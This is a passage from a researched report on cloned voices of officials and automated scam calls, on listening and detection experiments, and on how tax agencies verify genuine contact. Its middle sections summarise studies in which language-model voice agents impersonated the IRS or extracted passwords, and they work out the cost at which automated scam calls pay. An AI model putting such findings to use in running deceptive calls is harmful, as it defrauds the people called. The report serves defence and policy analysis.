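Advice to listen for faults in the voice is less reliable. In June 2025 the Canadian Anti-Fraud Centre's *Cyber officials warn Canadians of malicious campaign to impersonate high-profile public figures* told people to listen for a flat tone, unexpected background noise and choppy sentences. But a bad connection can make a real minister sound choppy, and better software removes these faults from a cloned voice. The FBI tells people to listen to tone and word choice, but concedes that a clone can sound nearly identical to the person. Someone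 who listens carefully and hears nothing odd may become more confident that the voice is real. The next section covers experiments that show how often that confidence is wrong.

The FBI has warned people not to assume that a message from a senior official is authentic, but this caution may lead them to ignore real messages. CyberScoop notes that officials in the Trump administration have regularly used Signal for government business. The government therefore can't give the public a simple rule that cabinet members never make contact that way, as tax authorities can about refunds. A foreign minister who ignores every unexpected Signal message from Washington may miss a real one from the secretary of state.

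### A voice from the sheriff's office

By October 2026 criminals were impersonating much less famous people. *Police Say Scammers Used AI to Clone a Sheriff's Voice* (Cole, 2026) reports that scammers left a resident of Osceola County, Florida, a voicemail in the cloned voice of Steve Moser of the county sheriff's office and also used his photograph. The callers invented arrest warrants and demanded money. The evidence of cloning is the sheriff's office's statement that Moser did not make the call. Moser is probably a captain, since the local television report that Cole relies on concerns a captain. Cole calls him the sheriff but also quotes Sheriff Chris Blackmon, and *AI scammers clone deputies' voices to demand money from Osceola County residents* (Lindsay, 2026) refers to a deputy.

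Few residents would recognise a captain's voice, but a copy might help convince someone who looks the officer up. They would find that he exists, that the photograph matches and, if there is a video of him, that the voice does too. People who looked up the spoofed IRS helpline number also found a match. Criminals' use of a county officer's voice suggests that cloning has become cheap enough for small frauds.

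Cole also mentions reports from Georgia and Pennsylvania of fake calls about warrants and missed jury duty. Those reports do not explicitly mention cloning, though they say the callers sometimes sounded like local officers. Snowden reports in *Lincoln County sheriff warns of increase in impersonation scams* that the sheriff's office warned in September of a fast-growing scam that uses AI voices to impersonate police.

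The scam is older than voice cloning. The sheriff's office in Volusia County, Florida, says that inmates of Georgia prisons keep scamming Floridians. In October it announced the arrest of a Georgia woman over a $15,000 fraud in which the criminals impersonated the office, as Lindsay (2026) reports in *Georgia woman arrested in $15K Volusia County sheriff impersonation scam*. Between January 2025 and July 2026 the FBI received 6,833 complaints about threats over missed jury duty or court dates, with losses of nearly $36 million. These made up about one in nine of its complaints of official impersonation but only about 2 per cent of the losses. The average loss was about $5,300, close to the average in the IRS scam a decade earlier. These figures do not show how many of the callers used AI.

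### Candidates' voices before the midterms

On 15 October 2026, less than three weeks before the midterm elections, the FBI warned in *Scammers Exploit 2026 U.S. Midterm Election to Perpetrate Multiple Fraud Schemes* (2026) that scammers use AI to produce realistic voices, images and messages that impersonate candidates, campaigns and government bodies. The FBI described fake investment pools, fake political committees, merchandise that never arrives and fake voter registration pages, but did not connect a cloned voice with any particular candidate or case. Markovic (2026) reported the warning under a more specific headline, *Scammers clone candidates' voices to steal cash and voter data*.

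Of these, the registration scheme is closest to an official impersonation scam. Scammers text or email people that they are not registered to vote and link to an imitation of their state's registration page, which collects their personal details. The scheme does not require a cloned voice. The FBI and the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, issued a joint warning the next day about possible AI-powered attacks on election officials and voters, according to EconoTimes' *FBI, CISA Warn of AI Cyber Threats Ahead of US Midterms* (2026). These warnings show what the agencies feared. The fake Biden robocall of 2024 remains the better-documented example of a cloned voice in an American election.

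### The federal response

On 5 November 2026 the Justice Department announced a Super Intelligence Task Force, named after the administration's new term for AI. The task force will pursue foreign states, criminal gangs, and people or firms that use AI for fraud, and set priorities and rules for prosecuting AI crimes (Stanciuc 2026, *US Justice Department sets up AI task force*). It will also be the department's main link to the White House's Super Intelligence Force. The department did not disclose the task force's staff or budget.

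The task force is to coordinate both civil and criminal cases, according to Dille (2026), in *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*. It will also absorb a unit that the department created in January to challenge state AI laws in federal court. The same body will therefore prosecute AI fraud and contest some state AI regulation. It is unclear whether it will challenge state laws on cloned voices, and Stanciuc's report does not mention voice cloning or the impersonation of officials.

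Two weeks later the Justice and Homeland Security departments announced a Threat Disruption Center to sort victims' complaints, map criminal networks and interrupt the flow of money abroad. Greig (2026, *DOJ, DHS partner on new unit tackling scams and cybercrime*) reports that the center had already moved to take down more than 1,600 scam websites and had added more than 6,600 cryptocurrency addresses to a screening network. These measures suit frauds that end in a payment but are less useful against an impostor who wants a governor's contact list.

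The Justice Department (2026) also said on 24 November that its prosecutors had acted in more than 400 scam cases since an executive order in March. The total covers scam networks and online fraud in general, so it does not show how many cases involved fake officials or AI. Prosecutors have brought at least one large deepfake case, accusing three men of defrauding companies of $129 million by posing as chief executives and lawyers to deceive accounting staff (Kapko, 2026, *Authorities accuse trio of using AI deepfakes to defraud $129M from businesses*).

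Prosecutors can charge someone who sends messages as Rubio without a new AI law, because posing as a federal officer and demanding money or documents is already a federal crime. The Truth in Caller ID Act, the basis of the penalty for the fake Biden robocalls, is less useful because it excludes messages between users of the same internet messaging service.

Finding the sender is harder. A Signal message doesn't pass through a chain of phone companies like the one that led investigators to Kramer, and Signal keeps very little data about its users. In response to past subpoenas, it could supply only the dates an account was created and last connected.

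## Experiments on synthetic voices and automated scam calls

The FBI and the Canadian Anti-Fraud Centre have told people to listen carefully to a suspicious caller's voice. Researchers have tested how much this helps by playing people recordings and asking which ones a machine produced. Others have measured how many people comply with automated voice agents, which use a language model to hold the conversation.

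### Listening to scam scripts

In *Can You Tell It's AI?*, Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026) asked 22 people to label 16 audio clips as AI, human or uncertain. The clips lasted 10 to 15 seconds and used the opening lines of four scam calls, including one from a supposed tax office that asked for the listener's account number and PIN within the hour. Two American men recorded the scripts, and a commercial speech generator read the same words in two stock male voices. Each script had a calm and an urgent version.

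Listeners were right 37.5 per cent of the time. Bhatti and colleagues call this reliably worse than guessing, since a coin toss would be right half the time, but they counted every "uncertain" as a wrong answer. Someone who chose "uncertain" for a quarter of the clips and tossed a coin for the rest would also score 37.5 per cent. The result is consistent with listeners being unable to hear any difference, and it is weak evidence that the AI voices systematically misled them.

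Listeners' most common answer was wrong for six of the eight AI clips and five of the eight human ones. They took hesitations, breathing and "um" as signs of a human, and a smooth or monotonous delivery as a sign of a machine. These clues did not help because the researchers had written the same hesitations into both versions. Nearly half the listeners were still "very confident" in at least five of their answers. The 41 per cent who had attended cybersecurity training got 9.6 clips wrong on average, compared with 10 for the whole group.

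The experiment had 22 listeners and 16 clips, too few for precise estimates. Its voices also did not imitate specific people, so the results are relevant to calls from an unknown "Officer Davis" but provide little evidence about calls in a minister's voice.

### Discriminability

Bhatti and colleagues also calculated discriminability, written d′ ("d-prime"), which measures how well listeners can tell AI voices from human ones, separately from any tendency to favor one answer. For example, someone who calls every voice AI will catch every fake but will also reject every real person. The measure therefore uses both the hit rate, the share of AI voices that the listener calls AI, and the false-alarm rate, the share of human voices that the listener calls AI.

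The theory assumes that each clip gives the listener an impression of how artificial it sounds. The impressions from AI clips form one bell curve and those from human clips form another, and d′ is the distance between the two peaks in standard deviations:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, so 50 per cent becomes 0 and 84 per cent becomes about 1. A listener who catches 84 per cent of the fakes and wrongly rejects 16 per cent of the real voices has a d′ of about 2. If the two rates are equal, d′ is 0.

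Bhatti and colleagues' listeners had a d′ near zero, meaning that they could barely tell AI voices from human ones. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 callers use an AI voice. A listener with a d′ of 0 who labels 40 per cent of all voices AI will apply that label to 40 of the 100 AI callers and 360 of the 900 human callers. One in ten of the callers labelled AI is AI, the same proportion as among all callers, so hearing the voice does not help this listener identify AI callers.

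### Larger listening studies

Studies with more people and more voices find that listeners do somewhat better than chance. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, cloned the voices of 220 people with software from ElevenLabs, whose product Kramer's magician used for the fake Biden call. They played single clips to 300 listeners, who labelled each one real or AI-generated. Müller and Choong (2026), in *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, repeated a 2021 online game that had used 13 older systems, this time asking 1,768 people to judge voices from 138 systems.

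In the table, d′ for the three larger studies is calculated from their average scores. The last column is based on the assumption that one caller in ten uses an AI voice.

| Study | Listeners | AI voices identified | Real voices identified | d′ | Chance that a voice labelled AI is AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online game, 2021 | 472 | 72.9% | 72.7% | 1.2 | 23% |
| Barrington and colleagues, 2025 | 300 | 60.8% | 67.4% | 0.7 | 17% |
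| Müller and Choong, 2026 | 1,768 | 71.2% | 64.1% | 0.9 | 18% |
| Bhatti and colleagues, 2026 | 22 | not given | not given | about 0 | 10% |

If one caller in ten used an AI voice, more than three-quarters of the voices that listeners labelled AI would belong to real people, even if they did as well as listeners in the studies with the best results. A meta-analysis of 56 studies, cited by Müller and Choong, found that people identified audio deepfakes with 62 per cent accuracy.

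Listeners seem to have become worse at telling real voices from fake ones since 2021, although Müller and Choong conclude that people are about as good at hearing fakes as they were then but more suspicious of real speech. Greater suspicion alone would have led listeners to catch more fakes as well as reject more real voices. In 2026, they rejected 36 per cent of real recordings and caught 71 per cent of fakes. With the 2021 d′, they would have caught about 80 per cent of fakes at that rejection rate. Suspicion therefore seems to have grown less than the fall in accuracy on real voices implies.

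The comparison over time is also imperfect. Two of the three collections that supplied the real recordings in 2026 date from after the first game, and the players were volunteers, most of them young. Players found fakes from commercial services hardest to detect, catching only 61 per cent of them, almost the same share as Barrington and colleagues' listeners caught. Criminals can easily buy access to such services.

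Some people may hear differences between real and synthetic speech but be unable to use them to tell the two apart. Erscoi and Kinnunen (2026), in *I Hear, Therefore I Trust*, asked 47 people to mark the parts of recordings they thought were synthetic. The participants detected fully synthetic speech less often than chance would predict, yet they rated real and synthetic speech differently on qualities such as how mechanical the voice sounded. In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, listeners' brains responded differently to the two kinds of voice after brief training, but the listeners were no better at telling them apart. In Müller and Choong's game, where players learned the right answer after every clip, accuracy rose from 67 per cent in the first five rounds to 71 per cent after 15 and then levelled off. A public campaign could hardly give people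 that much practice, and even then the gain was small.

### Recognising a particular person

Barrington and colleagues also ran a test more relevant to cloned officials. They played 304 people two clips with different words and asked whether the same person was speaking, without mentioning AI. When one clip was real and the other was a clone of the same speaker, the typical listener answered "same person" about 80 per cent of the time. The figure was 100 per cent for two real clips of one speaker and 11 per cent for two different people with similar voices, so listeners were good at telling real people apart but usually mistook a clone for the person it copied.

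The clips lasted about five seconds on average, and the listeners did not know the speakers. Someone who has worked with a minister for years might notice more. Barrington and colleagues point out that political speeches are unusual because most listeners know the speaker well. They add that people in an earlier study of such speeches did better than chance from the sound alone. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) describes experiments in which people found fake political speeches harder to spot when software generated the voice than when an actor performed it.

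*Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (Lavan, Irvine and colleagues, 2025) found that AI voices, unlike some AI-generated faces, do not seem more human than real ones.

### Automated calls in 2024

A synthetic voice can read a script without being able to handle questions. Two studies from 2024 tested agents that could hold a conversation.

Fang, Bowman and Kang (2024), in *Voice-Enabled AI Agents can Perform Common Scams*, had an agent attempt five kinds of scam, five times each, and it completed 36 per cent of the attempts. One of its five attempts to pose as the IRS and collect a gift card succeeded, in a call that lasted 86 seconds and cost 17 cents. A researcher played the victim and went along with the caller, so the study tested whether the agent could carry out the steps, not whether it could persuade anyone. Many of the failures came from misheard passwords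 and user names.

In *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks* (2024), Figueiredo, Carvalho and colleagues tested whether automated voice phishing ("vishing") calls could persuade people to disclose confidential information. They paid 240 people to play a secretary at an invented company and answer three calls, in one of which an automated agent asked for something confidential, such as a password. One group of 60 received no warning, and three other groups of 60 received increasingly explicit ones. Overall, 52 per cent disclosed the information, with the rate falling from 77 per cent among people who had no warning to 33 per cent among those who had the strongest one.

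Participants gave away invented data and risked nothing, which probably raised these rates. The study had no human callers for comparison. Yu and colleagues' human caller persuaded just over half of the older people who answered, but those people believed the call was about their own benefits. The similar percentages therefore aren't evidence that the machine was as persuasive as a person.

The results suggest that a convincing voice matters less than it seems. When the researchers revealed afterwards that the callers were AI, 82 per cent of participants said they had realised this immediately or after a few exchanges. Many must have disclosed the information anyway. A warning about what to protect more than halved the disclosures, although a warning in practice would have less effect because people would not hear it minutes before the call. About four in ten of those who gave nothing away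 had stalled the caller, for example by offering to pass the call to a colleague or suggesting an email. This resembles a call-back check, since the request moves to a channel the caller doesn't control.

The warnings also increased mistaken refusals. In the more strongly warned groups, some people refused to give another caller information that the company had made public, saying they lacked authorisation.

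### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

*Evaluating AI Models' Capability to Automate Voice Phishing Attacks* (Heiding, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 4,100 American adults. Each heard a recording or read a transcript of a scam call and said whether they would do what the caller asked. Across five scams, 16.5 per cent said they would or might comply, rising to 36 per cent for a caller posing as a relative in distress. Listeners rated the best AI voices about as highly as human ones. The strongest predictor of compliance was how persuasive the caller seemed.

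These figures come from answers to a hypothetical question and include people who were unsure. They also concern a single recording, whereas a live caller can respond to doubts. The study is therefore better evidence of which scams work than of how many people would pay.

In one experiment, participants exchanged text messages for a week with either an AI or a human, who eventually recommended an app. According to National CIO Review's *AI Outperforms Humans at Building Trust for Online Scams*, 46 per cent of those who chatted with the AI agreed to download it, against 18 per cent of those who chatted with a human. *Study finds bots more effective scammers than humans* (Gaetano, 2026) describes the experiment as a study of romance scams. A week of friendly messages differs greatly from a threatening call about unpaid tax, and downloading an app costs nothing. But the result makes it unsafe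 to assume that a human caller will always persuade more people than an AI.

Automated agents already make ordinary sales calls. A radio host in Brisbane took several minutes to realise that "Daniel", who had phoned about property, was an AI, according to ADM+S Centre's *AI cold-calling "real estate assistant" raises issues of consent, trust and transparency* (2026). This is one person's account, but several minutes is much longer than the few exchanges most participants said they needed in 2024.

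The best experiment on unsuspecting people predates these agents. In *Users Really Do Answer Telephone Scams* (2019), Tu and colleagues tested ten fake scam calls on 3,000 members of a university over a working week. Spoofed caller ID significantly increased the number of people who revealed their Social Security numbers, so controls on caller ID would make automated scam calls less effective too.

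### The break-even success rate

Scam calls break even when their success rate equals the cost of a call divided by the victim's loss, and they are profitable above that rate.

Figueiredo and colleagues put the cost of an average automated scam call at 39 cents, most of it for generating the voice. Victims of the IRS scam lost about $5,000 on average. At that loss, automated calls break even if about one in 12,800 succeeds.

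The table compares this with human callers. It assumes that a caller makes 15 calls in each paid hour, and the wages are illustrative.

| Caller | Cost per call | Break-even rate at a $5,000 loss |
|---|---|---|
| Person abroad at $3 an hour | $0.20 | 1 in 25,000 |
| Automated agent at 2024 prices | $0.39 | 1 in 12,800 |
| Person in the US at $20 an hour | $1.33 | 1 in 3,750 |

In 2024, the automated agent cost about $12.70 per hour of conversation, much less than an American caller but more than a low-paid caller abroad. A criminal using low-paid callers would not have saved money by replacing them with the agent, though prices may have fallen since.

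The cost of calling did not limit the IRS scam. If one call in 1,300 succeeded, a rough estimate for its peak week, the callers brought in almost $4 a call. An automated agent costing 39 cents a call could have succeeded little more than a tenth as often and still covered the cost of its calls. Calling costs matter more in scams that take small sums. At 39 cents a call, a scam that steals $50 at a time must succeed about once in 128 calls to cover its calling costs, which few mass scams could manage. At four cents a call, one success in 1,250 would be enough.

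Heiding and colleagues estimate lower profits for criminals. By their estimate, scam calls made by people paid American wages would lose about $27 an hour, while several AI models would earn $1 to $3 an hour. At that rate, repaying the cost of developing the system would take between seven months and almost two years of continuous calling. These results depend heavily on the assumed loss per victim and success rate. If each victim lost $5,000 and one call in 1,300 succeeded, even the American caller in the table would make money. Heiding and colleagues still see cheap automation, more than any unusual skill at persuasion, as the main danger of current systems.

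Automation could also remove a call centre's need for many workers in one place, the weakness that the raids near Mumbai exposed. A criminal group using automated agents would need far fewer staff, so police would find the group harder to locate and would have fewer people to arrest. The group could also grow without recruiting and training more callers.

### What remains scarce

Automated agents still need phone numbers that networks have not blocked. TIGTA began investigating a number after more than three people reported it, and a machine that makes more calls from each number would reach that threshold sooner. Measures such as limits on SIM cards and penalties for careless carriers therefore still work against automated calls, and may matter more as labour becomes less of a constraint.

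Criminals are trying to get around this shortage of phone lines. Muncaster (2026), in *Researchers Warn of AI-Enhanced Phone Fraud Ecosystem*, reports a warning from the security company Human Security that AI is making it much easier to run phone farms, which are collections of phones controlled by one operator. Lines may therefore become less scarce too, although each one still needs a connection that a network can cut off.

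Moving the money is also difficult to automate. A criminal with twice as many victims needs about twice as many bank accounts, cards and accomplices. One manager of IRS scam runners in Texas took an eighth of the money as commission, or $625 on a $5,000 loss. At one success in 1,300 calls, finding one victim would have cost about $510 with automated calls and about $260 with the low-paid workers in the table. Making the calls free would save criminals less than this commission. Delays on suspicious transfers and the closure of mule accounts therefore affect automated scams as much as human ones.

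### Automated detection of synthetic speech

Under test conditions, software recognises synthetic speech better than people do. The detector in Müller and Choong's game classified 94.5 per cent of the clips correctly. It was less accurate on newer kinds of generator, scoring 83.7 per cent, for example, on systems that, like VALL-E, predict speech piece by piece.

Detectors often do much worse on recordings from outside the laboratory. *AI-Driven Cybersecurity Threats* (Erukude, Marella and Veluru, 2026) cites a benchmark of real-world material on which the scores of audio detectors fell by 48 per cent. This score, called AUC, is the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen fake as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real clip. Guessing would score 0.5, and a fall of 48 per cent would bring an almost perfect detector close to that level. *V.O.I.C.E (Voice, Ownership, Identity,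 Control, Expression)* (Sharma, Krishnagiri and colleagues, 2026) also reports that many detection methods fail on recordings that circulate in public.

Even the 94.5 per cent detector would raise many false alarms if few callers used AI. Suppose it is equally accurate for AI and human voices, and 100 of 10,000 callers use an AI voice. It would flag about 95 of those 100, but also about 545 of the 9,900 human callers, so only about 15 per cent of its warnings would be right. Müller and Choong suggest sending uncertain cases to human reviewers, because people and machines make different mistakes. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* cites a comparison that found people and machines have overlapping weaknesses, which would make this combination less useful.

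Barrington and colleagues note that most detection techniques analyse recordings after the event, and that monitoring every phone line and video call would raise privacy concerns. Even a perfect detector of synthetic voices would not tell people whether a call is official, because a government agency may use a synthetic voice for a genuine reminder, and the IRS callers were human. One of Bhatti and colleagues' participants assumed that a bank had generated the scam call for customer service.

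Software can instead look for signs of a scam in what the caller says. *SCRIPTMIND* (2026) describes a system that follows a conversation, predicts what a scammer will say next and warns the person being called. The researchers tested it with a video of a call in which a fake prosecutor accuses the listener of involvement in a crime, comparing people who received its warnings with people who did not. Such software could detect scams by both human and automated callers. But it would need access to the content of private calls and would have to distinguish a fake prosecutor from a real investigator calling about a real case.

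## Genuine official messages mistaken for scams, and ways to confirm them

Someone who hangs up on a real investigator and software that flags the investigator's call as a scam both reject a genuine message. Complaint figures don't capture these false rejections, but two experiments that mixed genuine messages with fakes give some idea of how common they are. In *Can you spot a scam?*, Kubilay, Raiber and colleagues (2023) showed 1,000 people in Kenya text messages that had circulated there, some from scammers and some from banks and phone companies. Before receiving any advice, participants labelled 34 per cent of the genuine messages as scams. In *Assessing Vulnerability to Social Security Scams*, Robb and Wendel (2021) tested Americans on emails, letters and texts, including real ones from the Social Security Administration. Participants without training labelled 33 per cent of the genuine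 messages as fake.

People probably mistake genuine messages for scams less often in daily life than in these studies. Both teams deliberately included messages that were hard to judge, and people who know they are looking for scams will suspect more messages.

Outside experiments, the evidence comes mostly from people who deal with the consequences. SSA investigators have met witnesses who refused to believe the investigators were federal agents. LITRG, which gives tax guidance to people on low incomes in Britain, writes that tax debts often begin when someone is afraid to open a real HMRC letter or to find out whether it is real. It gives no figure, and worry about what the letter says may matter as much as fear of fraud. In the United States, *Essential, Yet Overlooked* (Oommen and Sharma, 2026) describes an interview with an older woman with very little sight who stopped answering unknown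 numbers after someone tried to defraud her by phone and criminals stole a relative's identity. This makes her safer from fake officials, but she will also miss genuine official calls from numbers she doesn't know.

### Genuine messages with the marks of a scam

Agencies sometimes cause people to mistake genuine messages for scams. HMRC tells people that a message could be a scam if it is unexpected, offers a refund or asks for personal information such as bank details. But a list of genuine contacts from HMRC (2026) includes an email that may do all three. If an employer has asked HMRC to review its staff's National Insurance (social security) payments, HMRC may write to or email an employee to say that a refund is due and explain how to provide bank details. This is an exception to HMRC's rule that it never announces refunds by email.

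Other entries on the list would also worry a careful person. HMRC may phone an employer and ask for a breakdown of one employee's pay and deductions. Research companies such as Verian and Ipsos contact taxpayers on HMRC's behalf, and many people have never heard of these firms. HMRC also plays recorded messages to people who are behind with their payments, and some of the messages explain how to pay. HMRC doesn't ask for personal information in these messages, but many scams also begin with an automated call about a tax debt.

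The Australian Taxation Office uses a private debt collector, recoveriescorp, which may phone, text, email or write to people about money they owe. A taxpayer who has never heard of the company has good reason to doubt that the contact is genuine.

### What warnings do to trust in genuine messages

Kubilay and colleagues tested advice like that commonly given by banks and phone companies. Participants judged six messages, and then half the participants read tips about spelling mistakes, unknown senders, shortened links and requests for PINs or passwords. Everyone then judged six more messages. The tips raised the share of scams that people recognised by 8 percentage points, but lowered the share of genuine messages they recognised by 9 points, or by 7 among people paid for correct answers. The tips also made people more confident.

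Robb and Wendel compared written tips with training. In the training, which took about four and a half minutes, people judged six mock messages, three fake and three genuine. After each one, they learned the answer and what to look for in that message. Another group read the SSA's existing warnings, and a control group read about internet addiction. Some days later, everyone judged 12 new messages, seven of them fake.

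The table shows the share of each kind that people recognised. The last column gives d′, a measure of how well people can tell two things apart, calculated here from the group averages.

| Study and group | Fakes recognised | Genuine messages recognised | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya, no tips | 69% | 71% | 1.0 |
| Kenya, tips | 77% | 62% | 1.0 |
| US, control | 68% | 67% | 0.9 |
| US, written tips | 69% | 65% | 0.9 |
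| US, existing SSA warnings | 66% | 66% | 0.8 |
| US, interactive training | 74% | 75% | 1.3 |

The Kenyan tips made people more likely to call any message a scam, but no better at telling scams from genuine messages (d′ was unchanged). In the American test, neither the written tips nor the SSA's warnings had a significant effect. Only the interactive training reduced both missed scams and false alarms, perhaps because it showed people what genuine messages look like.

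Greater suspicion can still be worthwhile. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 messages are scams. Advice with the Kenyan effect would lead people to catch 8 more of the 100 scams and reject 81 more of the 900 genuine messages. If one in 20 accepted scams led to a $5,000 loss, each accepted scam would cost $250 on average. The advice would then be worthwhile if each rejected genuine message cost less than about $25. Ignoring a bank's advertisement costs nothing, but ignoring a reminder about a tax return can lead to a penalty of more than $25.

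The training improved people's judgement of emails but not of texts, and its effect on letters was not statistically significant. The study did not test phone calls. About three and a half days after training, people got 1.1 more answers right than the control group, but after eleven and a half days the gain was only 0.56. In a second experiment, which used a realistic email program, the training again helped people catch fakes, but the fall in genuine messages wrongly rejected was not statistically significant.

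Anti-scam training can make people warier of genuine messages, but this effect may fade. In *ShieldUp!*, Roy, G and Mukherjee (2025) ran a trial with 3,000 people in India, some of whom played a 15-minute game that taught them how scammers manipulate people. Immediately afterwards, players spotted more scams but were also warier of genuine offers such as cashback. After 21 days the extra wariness had gone, but players were still better at spotting scams. The researchers did not retest the control group at that point, and the genuine items were commercial offers, so the trial gives only modest reassurance that wariness of official messages, such as tax letters, would also fade.

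General warnings have done less well. In *Trustworthiness Evaluations of Search Results* (2023), a banner about the reputation of sources lowered people's trust in accurate search results by about a quarter of a scale point and left their trust in false ones unchanged. In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, people watched a fake video of someone admitting guilt. A general warning that deepfakes exist did not make them more likely to think this video was fake, but it did lead them to judge the person less guilty. A similar warning might lead people to discount a genuine admission.

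A warning that a particular video is fake works better. *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* reports an experiment with about 1,000 people in which such a warning accounted for about 18 per cent of the variation in how fake they thought a deepfake was, and 6 per cent of the variation in how reliable they found it. The warning does not remove the video's influence, which persisted in the study of fake admissions even among people who said they believed the warning. *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings* reports that warning labels also did not help viewers see a video's flaws for themselves, so the labels' effect depends on trust in whoever issues them.

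People may need more than one warning about a phone scam. In the *SCRIPTMIND* experiments with a fake prosecutor's call, 30 people who received a single warning were only slightly more suspicious (a quarter of a standard deviation) than 30 who received none. The difference was not statistically significant, but a sample of 60 is too small to rule out a useful effect.

The evidence supports warning people about scams, but not relying on lists of warning signs. Agencies could also remove those signs from their own messages. In Kenya, the tips significantly reduced recognition of genuine messages only when the messages had features the tips warned about, such as a shortened link. That comparison used only four genuine messages, two with such features and two without, but rewording official texts takes little effort.

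### Contact that people can expect

In July 2023 the IRS ended most unannounced visits to homes and businesses by its revenue officers, the unarmed employees who collect overdue taxes and tax returns. Officers had made such visits for decades. The IRS said the visits could be dangerous for its staff, and that scammers posing as IRS agents had left the public confused about who was at the door.

Revenue officers now first send a 725-B letter to arrange a meeting, which gives the taxpayer time to check the letter with the IRS and gather documents. Officers still arrive unannounced in a few situations, such as to serve a summons or seize property. The IRS expected fewer than a few hundred such visits a year, compared with tens of thousands under the old policy.

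The change reduces both errors. When officers regularly turned up without warning, a householder who shut the door on every supposed tax collector would have turned away some real ones. The same householder will now almost always be right. A criminal can still forge the letter, but then has to wait, which gives the victim time to check it. Nobody seems to have measured whether fewer people now turn genuine officers away.

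HMRC also uses letters to prepare people for later contact, and says that using more than one method can add security. Its guidance, dating from July 2021, lists the contacts that may come by several methods. A person can check a call by finding the matching entry and comparing the dates, the method and what HMRC says it will not ask for. For example, one entry in July 2026 covered emails and texts from Ipsos about income tax, sent only between 23 and 29 July.

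The list has become harder to use as it has grown, from 22 entries in November 2022 (HMRC, 2022) to more than 40 by July 2026. For many entries, HMRC says it will write or phone, but not that it will write first, so a call without a letter may still be genuine. A match on the list shows only that HMRC is contacting people about that subject. Criminals can read the list and pose as Ipsos in a week when Ipsos is due to contact people. HMRC tells some overseas sellers that its emails will include a link to the list as evidence that it uses email for this purpose, but a fake email could include the same link.

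### Calling the agency back

A call-back check avoids this weakness because it verifies a particular contact. HMRC debt collectors still visit people at home, and HMRC explains how to confirm that one is genuine. The visitor shows a card with a name, photograph and serial number. The householder notes the name and serial number, phones HMRC on 0300 200 3862 and asks an adviser to confirm that the collector works there. The card alone proves little, since criminals can print one, and a phone number supplied by the visitor is no use for this check.

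*Verify or report a scam* (ATO, 2025) advises Australians who doubt a message from the tax office not to reply to it, but to ring the office on 1800 008 540. Recoveriescorp has a separate number, so people have to find the right one for each organisation. Singapore avoids this with a single helpline for all suspected scams.

Call-back checks also take time for both the agency and the person checking. The agency must have staff to answer, and a scam wave can overwhelm them, as happened at the SSA's field offices. HMRC and the ATO do not say in their guidance how many people use these checks, so it is hard to tell whether the checks reach many of the people who need them.

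HMRC sometimes rings from 0300 200 3884, and it asks people who block unknown callers to let that number through. But because HMRC makes calls from this number, networks can't put it on a Do Not Originate list, so seeing it on a phone's screen doesn't prove that HMRC is calling.

### Australia's texts, inbox and app

Australia's register of text sender names opened for registration on 30 November 2025. Since 1 July 2026, phone companies have had to replace any unregistered name with "Unverified" and group those texts separately from registered ones (Pothapala, Singh and colleagues, *BVI*, 2026). Separate grouping would have helped Niamh, the woman who lost A$300,000 after a fake text appeared in her bank's thread. However, the register does not affect texts from ordinary mobile numbers, and neither does HMRC's block on misuse of its sender name.

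The deputy chair of the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission, the national consumer regulator, said in an Australian Taxation Office (ATO) announcement that "the ATO and myGov do not use links in their messages". myGov is the government's shared sign-in for tax, welfare and health services. Under this rule, a text with a link to a tax refund page is fake, whatever sender it shows. The rule does not help with a fake text that gives a phone number to ring. It also makes genuine texts less convenient, because recipients have to find the website or open the app themselves.

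HMRC's rules on links in texts are less simple. HMRC promises that its texts about applications to register for VAT, a sales tax, will not link directly to any website. Other HMRC texts send people to guidance on the government's website, so British taxpayers can't treat every link as a sign of fraud.

A digital mailbox lets an agency leave links and private details out of its texts and emails. With myGov, government services send letters to an online inbox. The person receives a short notification, opens the myGov app or types in the site's address, signs in and reads the letter. A criminal can fake the notification, but someone who ignores any link in it and signs in independently will find no letter. Denmark has required residents aged 15 and over to receive official mail digitally since November 2014, unless they have an exemption, and more than nine in ten do so, according to Danish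 government statistics.

A criminal who links another myGov account to someone's tax record could read the letters in that person's mailbox and redirect refunds. The tax office's app therefore alerts users when their tax account is linked to a different myGov account or when their bank details change, according to ATO (2026). Users can lock their tax account, which stops refunds and online access. Genuine changes also trigger alerts, so the ATO suggests that tax agents tell clients before changing their bank details, to avoid a false alarm.

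In April 2026 the tax office added a way to confirm a call while it is in progress. Users must already have the ATO app and have registered their phone with it. When someone rings claiming to be from the tax office, the user opens the app, signs in and selects "verify call". If the call is genuine, a notification should appear within 30 seconds. If none appears, the user should hang up.

Unlike caller ID or a familiar voice, the notification gives a citizen confirmation from the agency during the call. The citizen does not need to find a phone number or wait for an adviser. Hanging up when no notification appears is safe only if the notification is reliable, and a weak internet connection could make a real call look fake. The tax office's announcement also does not say whether the check covers calls from recoveriescorp.

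The feature's security against a determined criminal depends on how it links a notification to a particular call. A criminal could phone the ATO posing as a taxpayer while an accomplice phones that taxpayer posing as the ATO. If the app checked only whether the ATO had a call open about that taxpayer, it would confirm the accomplice's call as genuine.

The ATO has not said how many people use its call verification feature. It received almost 7,500 reports of impersonation scams in July 2025, the start of the tax season, which gives a baseline. The Institute of Public Accountants welcomed the feature but asked for a similar one for tax agents (Brownlee, 2026, *IPA calls for ATO to expand call verification feature to tax agents*).

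A 2025 law requires Australian banks, phone companies and digital platforms to prevent, detect and disrupt scams, with penalties of up to A$50 million for each breach. Most of their detailed duties start only after 31 March 2027. The penalties could lead companies to block genuine messages more often, unless regulators monitor wrongly blocked messages as well as missed scams.

### People whom these checks leave out

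Many of these checks assume that a person can see a screen. Oommen and Sharma interviewed 16 blind or low-vision people (13 in their account of recruitment) and analysed 219 Reddit posts. They studied how citizens prove their identity to American agencies rather than the reverse, but apps and mailboxes depend on the same kind of sign-in.

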